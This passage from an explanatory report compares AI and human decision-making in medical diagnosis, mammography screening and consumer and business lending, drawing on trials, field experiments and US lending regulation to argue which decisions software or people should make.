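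The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount, but mostly because radiologists found 76 more cancers, and only slightly because 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the 76 might never have harmed the women, who would then have had treatment they did not need. Later screening rounds should show how many were dangerous cancers caught early.

Even if the AI prevented no interval cancers, it cut the number of readings by 44% without any sign of worse screening, which matters because radiologists are in short supply. The design also avoids the worst problem with the hiring software that left 950 applications unread, because a radiologist still reads every scan, though scans with low scores get less attention. A radiologist might look less carefully at a scan with a low score and no markings, but the trial would have captured that effect because it tested the whole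 process, not just the software. However, the trial tested only one AI system in one country, and a clinic with less experienced radiologists might lose more by giving up the second reading.

### When the AI diagnoses better than the physician

Each of these designs relies on a clinician to improve the final decision. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 gives reason to question whether clinicians do so, at least for difficult diagnoses. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, request information and weigh the evidence before answering.

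ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes a simulation in which the AI and the physicians each began with a few details about a patient, then asked questions or ordered tests. A second AI system supplied the answers from the original records, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. The very hard cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the more typical ones came from emergency department records.

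| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83% | 36% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and online references. Physicians without these resources scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The simulated panel accounts for only part of the system's accuracy. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model working alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, using tests and visits that would have cost an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, so the panel's main contribution in that comparison was avoiding unnecessary tests.

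A physician who always kept their own diagnosis when the system disagreed would bring accuracy on the hard cases back down to 36%. A more selective physician could do better, but the formula for joint accuracy sets a demanding standard. With a system that is right 83.2% of the time, review helps only if

*r / w > 0.832 / 0.168 ≈ 5*,

where *r* and *w* are, as before, the shares of wrong answers corrected and right answers overturned. Correcting an error here means finding the right disease, which is harder than noticing that the system's answer is wrong. If physicians managed it for a fifth of the errors, they could overturn at most 4% of the right answers before their review did more harm than good. On the emergency cases, the ratio would have to exceed about 4.

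These results are strong evidence against letting a generalist dismiss such a system's diagnosis without further checks. They are less relevant to who should decide on treatment, because the test did not cover it. A physician who accepts the diagnosis still has to judge, for example, whether the patient is strong enough for surgery.

### What simulated cases leave out

Doctors had eventually diagnosed the published cases, often with the help of specialists and over many days. The 36% is the score of a generalist working alone, but hospitals don't usually leave their hardest cases to one generalist. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists.

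Journals also choose cases because they are unusual and instructive. A system that is good at recognising rare diseases might suspect them too often in ordinary patients. Suppose a disease affects one in 1,000 people with a certain symptom, and the system detects 90% of those who have it but wrongly suggests it for 2% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it would suggest the disease about 21 times, and about 20 of those suggestions would be wrong. A test made up of patients with serious diseases cannot measure that 2% error rate, which would determine how many people had unnecessary scans and biopsies.

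In a simulation, the file also already contains the information, because a clinician noticed a symptom, examined the patient and recorded the findings. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, play down their drinking or describe pain in a misleading way. The same limitation applies to a study published in *Science* in April 2026, which used real emergency records. WRVO (2026), a public radio station, reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced doctors overall when each diagnosed patients at three points, from arrival to admission. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the research but pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

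An AI system can score well on final diagnoses and still be weak at earlier steps. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general-purpose language models on 29 cases. All 21 named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider. That list matters most when a patient has just arrived and nobody has ordered any tests.

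AMIE's results in Boston suggest that the gap between AI and doctors may be smaller with ordinary patients, although AMIE is a different system from MAI-DxO and the doctors in its study had seen its suggestions. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that includes AMIE's clinic. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of physicians who assess the patients independently. This comparison should be fairer, but Microsoft has not announced a start date.

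### Which design suits which clinical decision

For triage, software can decide how much attention a case gets, as long as every case gets some. The MASAI mammography trial is the best evidence for this, and speed makes the approach attractive in emergency departments too. But in a waiting room, unlike in mammography screening, moving one patient forward moves another back. A hospital could let the software raise a patient's urgency but allow only a nurse to lower it, and could set a maximum wait for everyone. The hospital should also see evidence of the software's accuracy before using it, because staff wouldn't have time to review each ranking. This lack of time is the FDA's reason for regulating software for urgent decisions as a device.

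Diagnosis suits a combination of AMIE's design and Penda's. The software can interview the patient and organise the record, the clinician can enter a diagnosis, and the software can then raise an alert if it disagrees. The results for MAI-DxO suggest that the clinician should not settle a serious disagreement just by overruling the software. A further test or a second doctor should settle it when the possible harm is large enough. In its simplest form, the rule is to test when

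*p × H > C*,

where *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease the software suggests, *H* is the harm that finding it now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the test, including its risks. If the harm is equivalent to $50,000 and the test costs $800, a 4% probability justifies the test, because the expected harm is $2,000. A 1% probability does not, because the expected harm is only $500. Recording that calculation would also give a doctor who declines the test a better defence in court. It requires calibrated probabilities, and a system tested only on very sick patients may not provide them. For a narrow task with strong evidence, such as screening for diabetic eye disease, the software can make the decision itself.

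The choice of treatment should stay with the patient and the doctor. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which can cause incontinence, and regular monitoring, which carries some risk that the cancer will spread. Even with a perfect diagnosis, he would still have to decide which risk to accept. Software can set out the evidence for each option without recommending one, then check the doctor's order for a dangerous dose or interaction, as AI Consult checks a clinician's plan. Renewing a prescription, as in Utah's pilot, is easier to automate if the patient's health has not changed, because the doctor and patient have already chosen the treatment.

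## Lending

Software has decided routine consumer credit applications for decades, but it has only recently begun to make decisions about job applicants and patients. Lenders began buying credit scoring systems in the late 1950s. Today a bank usually answers an application for a credit card or a small personal loan by comparing a score with a cut-off, and no employee reads the file. Employees handle the applications that the software can't settle and the refusals that customers dispute. A lender is therefore choosing which decisions to give back to people, rather than which to hand over to software, as an employer or a hospital usually is.

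A lender has good evidence only about the applicants it approved, because it learns whether they repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

### From application to answer

A typical application goes through six steps:

1. The lender collects data from the application form, a credit agency and sometimes the applicant's bank account.
2. A model turns the data into a score, which corresponds to an estimated risk of default.
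3. Fixed policy rules exclude some applicants whatever their score, such as anyone who went bankrupt in the past year.
4. The software approves applicants below one level of risk, declines those above a higher level, and refers those in between. The range in between is the *referral band*.
5. An underwriter, an employee who assesses loans, reads each referred file, may ask for more documents, and decides.
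6. The software sets the interest rate, usually from a table based on the score.

Because of the last step, a score can still hurt a borrower whom an underwriter has approved. On a £12,000 loan over five years, a borrower who pays 14% interest instead of 9% pays about £1,800 more. If the underwriter can't change the rate, the software has decided it.

### How wide to make the referral band

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and would normally refuse anyone with an estimated risk above 10%. An underwriter spends 15 minutes on each referred file. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the choice of band changes who decides.

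| Estimated risk that leads to referral | Software approves | Underwriter decides | Software declines | Underwriter hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 8–12% | 6,400 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 275 |
| 6–15% | 5,500 | 2,600 | 1,900 | 650 |
| 4–20% | 4,200 | 4,600 | 1,200 | 1,150 |
| Everything above 10% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 750 |

Widening the band from 8–12% to 6–15% raises the share of cases that people decide from 11% to 26%. Ruth Adeyemi, the caterer whose estimated risk was 14%, would then get a human decision instead of an automatic refusal.

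The software would have approved more than half of the files in the 6–15% band anyway. The bank could instead have an underwriter decide every case above 10%, so that software alone never refused anyone. This would take 100 more hours a month. A bank that is mainly concerned about bad loans has more reason to check the approvals.

The bank's own profit gives it a reason to refer some cases and not others. If it earns *G* when a borrower repays and loses *D* when one defaults, it should lend when the risk of default *p* satisfies

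*p < G / (G + D)*.

If the bank gains £1,000 from a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default, the limit is a 10% risk of default. At a risk of 14%, the bank would expect to lose £400 on each loan. Suppose one file in five at that level contains evidence the model missed, such as a hospital letter, and this evidence lowers the risk to 4%. Each of those loans is worth an expected £600 to the bank, so reading all the files gains an average of £120 per file, far more than the cost of 15 minutes of an underwriter's time. If only one file in 100 contains such evidence, the average gain is £6, which is less than the cost of reading the file.

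This is the deferral rule from the lender's point of view, and it explains why lenders automate small loans. On a £300 store card, even a perfect underwriter could not save the lender enough to cover the cost of reading the application. The calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss, which may be much larger than the bank's. A caterer who can't buy a van could lose a season's work, while the bank loses £600.

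SIFMA, the financial industry association, told Colorado that using automation to select applications for human review should not count as influencing the decision. That is reasonable when an underwriter then reads the applicant's file with an open mind, but not when the same automated process rejects an applicant without human review.

### Overrides in both directions

Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a *low-side override*, the lender approves someone whose score is too low, perhaps because an illness explains the missed payments. In a *high-side override*, the lender refuses someone whose score is high enough, perhaps because the underwriter knows that the applicant's employer is about to close.

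A lender can check low-side overrides against repayments. Suppose underwriters approve 200 people whose average estimated risk is 13%. If the overrides were no better than chance, about 26 of them would default. If only 14 do, the underwriters are probably noticing something the model doesn't capture. If 30 do, the overrides have added nothing, and the lender should review the underwriters' reasons for them.

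High-side overrides are harder to check because the lender never makes the loan. The lender can search credit agency records for the applicants' later loans from other lenders, or approve a small random sample of these applicants and accept some losses.

Loan officers can get around a credit score by changing its inputs, which a count of overrides does not catch. In 2013 Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a bank that gave its loan officers no discretion but rewarded them for the number of loans they made. When an application failed, officers often re-entered it with different figures until it passed, and loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often. A lender should therefore log changes to the inputs as well as overrides.

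The lender should also compare how often underwriters make exceptions for applicants of different races with similar scores. This is difficult in the United States because lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so for other loans they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### Two field experiments on discretion

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that lend to other businesses by selling them goods on credit. The companies averaged more than 7,000 customers each and relied on a firm called Credit2B, whose neural network produced a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Some companies required their staff to follow the recommendation strictly, while others allowed small departures without a senior manager's approval.

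At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, an on-screen slider. Staff could use it to raise or lower a customer's limit if they had private information. The other companies saw only the recommended figure. None of the companies in either group knew they were in an experiment.

Over the next three months, the companies with the slider departed further from the recommendations. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more than those of the other companies' customers. However, all the improvement in credit risk came from very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media. For other borrowers, the slider made no detectable difference.

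Staff also used the slider to compete. When several suppliers wanted the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more orders. This may have been worthwhile, since suppliers want sales as well as prompt payment, but a monitoring system that tracked only late payments would record it as bad judgement.

The companies without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones. The experiment was also short. Anna Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

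Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams compared human and automated underwriting more directly in *Rise of the Machines*. A large car lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other. According to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, the experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states. Automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider around thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

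The two experiments involved different kinds of difficulty, which may explain why people helped with difficult borrowers in one and did worst with difficult loans in the other. A supplier that has dealt with a small firm for years may know things about it that no database contains, whereas a complex car loan has many figures to combine, which software does better. The people in the car experiment also competed against the software, while the suppliers started from its recommendation and adjusted it. Together, the results suggest that a lender should refer a case to a person because the model lacks information about it, and not simply because it looks risky or complicated.

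### Loan officers who work with AI

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. According to their slides, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have made them since then with an AI's recommendations. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more *soft information*, meaning facts that don't fit into a standard data field, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

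*Discussion*, a set of conference slides about the study, lists examples of such facts from the officers' written comments: business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow. The loans were typically for several hundred thousand yuan, or tens of thousands of dollars, which is large enough to justify a phone call.

Miao Liu studied how loan officers used the figures they had, in more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. A machine learning model predicted default from the recorded data much better than the officers did. The officers paid attention to only a few striking figures, such as a jump in cash flow, but they used those figures to decide what to ask about and so learned things that the model could not. Software that evaluates the accounts and flags what looks odd would leave officers to ask the questions, which is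 the part of the work they do best.

How a lender presents the software to its staff may matter too. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu described a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Encouraging staff is cheaper than redesigning the software, but the effect may fade once they have more applications to review.

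Banks have also begun to use language models to draft credit memos, in which an analyst sets out a borrower's finances and risks before someone approves a loan. In 2023 Teixeira and colleagues had a model write reports on 100 credit applications. In blind comparisons, credit analysts preferred the model's reports to those written by their colleagues in 60% to 90% of cases. This is evidence of good writing and perhaps of good analysis, but it doesn't show that the reports would help banks make better loans.

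A memo that recommends an answer can also introduce bias. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several language models real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical White applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions closed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in rates. A bank should run the same test on any model it uses and repeat it after each update.

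### Facts and prejudices

A loan officer who is free to consider a hospital letter is also free to act on a dislike of the applicant's accent. There is good evidence that people use discretion in both ways.

In 2016 Rajkamal Iyer and colleagues studied a US website on which members of the public lent to one another. The lenders could not see a borrower's exact credit score, but they predicted default 45% more accurately than the score did. They used the rest of the financial record and softer information in the listing. The softer information helped most in judging less creditworthy borrowers.

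In 2021, Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applications to examiners more or less at random. Among applicants who were only just approved, immigrants and older people were more profitable than others, so the examiners had been holding them to a higher standard. The lender had judged its examiners by short-term results, which showed no bias. The researchers concluded that a model trained to predict long-term profit could have raised profits and removed the bias.

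Sabrina Howell and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses. Lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so they had little financial reason to turn anyone away. Black-owned firms got their loans mostly from automated lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent to more Black-owned firms.

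Automation does not fully remove unequal treatment. In a 2019 study of US mortgages, Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more than others with the same credit risk, and that the gap was about 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson showed in 2021 that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, partly because their credit files contain less information. These applicants would benefit most from an underwriter's extra facts, but would also be harmed most by an underwriter's prejudice. A lender that refers them to an underwriter therefore needs to limit what the underwriter sees, for example by hiding names, and to check the results by group.

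### Giving reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for Regulation B, which implements the law and covers both business and personal credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* makes clear that the regulation applies whether a person or a scoring system evaluates the application.

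In its official commentary, the CFPB asks lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for an adverse action, and considers more than four unlikely to help. It says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Mondaq's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action* explains that telling applicants they "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

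With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the main reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose people who just pass average 48 points for income, 45 for how much of their existing credit they use, and 40 for time with their bank. A refused applicant has 20, 30 and 35. The shortfalls are 28, 15 and 5, so the main reasons are income and use of existing credit. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, which could put the reasons in a different order. In a neural network the factors interact, so the lender needs a more elaborate method to divide up the score, and two reasonable methods can again give different answers.

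Under this rule, if the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons given must come from the score. If an application falls in the referral band, between approval and refusal, and an underwriter declines it, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. The software therefore has to record what the underwriter relied on at the time. A plausible reason written afterwards by a language model would not meet the requirement unless it was the real reason.

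The CFPB said explicitly in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the regulation it interpreted still applies.

A larger change came in April 2026 with CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July. It keeps the duty to give reasons but amends the regulation on three other subjects. Most importantly, it removes *disparate impact*, the principle that a policy can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good enough justification, even when nobody intended it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

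Two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued on 29 October to challenge the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

If the rule stands, it will affect automated lending more than human lending. An underwriter who treats Black applicants worse because of their race still breaks the law. A model that does not use race but penalises something closely related to race would be much harder to challenge under this act. The reasons in a refusal letter would not reveal the problem, because each one could be accurate.

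### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026 the main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and giving independent experts enough authority to force changes. It also suggests checking the quality of expert judgement against outcomes when a model's design relies heavily on that judgement. Lenders could check overrides against outcomes in the same way.

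The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers only part of a modern lending process. The statistical score counts as a "model", but a fixed rule against lending to recent bankrupts does not, and the language model that drafts the credit memo is also excluded. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage such tools under their general duties.

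In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The OCC calls these technologies "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure and by how much power the bank gives the system, not by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This distinction is sensible as long as people read the drafts before approving them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

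*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They thought overall accountability mattered more, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before AI. Earlier in the year, financial firms had told the Bank of England that their usual controls were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core operations, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

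At a bank, this would mean that a named executive answers for the cut-off, the referral band and the table of interest rates. An underwriter who reviews one loan at a time can't change any of them, and may not notice if they are wrong. But making an executive accountable for the whole process would not have led anyone to find Adeyemi's hospital letter. Even a bank with excellent default figures can refuse people it would have approved if someone had read their files.

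### Matching the loan to the design

| Loan | Who should decide | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, store credit and small personal loans | Software | An easy way for applicants to correct data or add facts |
| Car loans to people with full credit files | Software | Regular checks of defaults, refusals and prices by group |
| Mortgages and larger personal loans | Software may approve, but an underwriter decides before any refusal | Time to read the file and power to change the result |
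| Any sizeable loan with missing or contradictory data | An underwriter, whatever the score | A request to the applicant for the missing facts |
| Loans to small firms with few public records, and large business loans | A loan officer, with evidence from AI | Recorded reasons, later compared with repayments |

The evidence is strongest for car loans, where software did better in a randomised experiment. For small firms, the evidence comes from suppliers' credit and lenders in China, so a bank elsewhere should test whether its own officers improve its lending decisions. The case for human review of mortgage refusals rests more on what the applicant stands to lose than on proof that underwriters are more accurate.

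A referral band based only on the score will miss some of the applications that most need human review. A firm without public accounts may get a high, middling or low score, but any of these would be based on little information. The software should therefore refer files for missing information as well as for borderline risk. For the largest loans, a language model can assemble the accounts, link each figure to its source and list any inconsistencies, but it should leave the recommendation blank for the loan officer to write.
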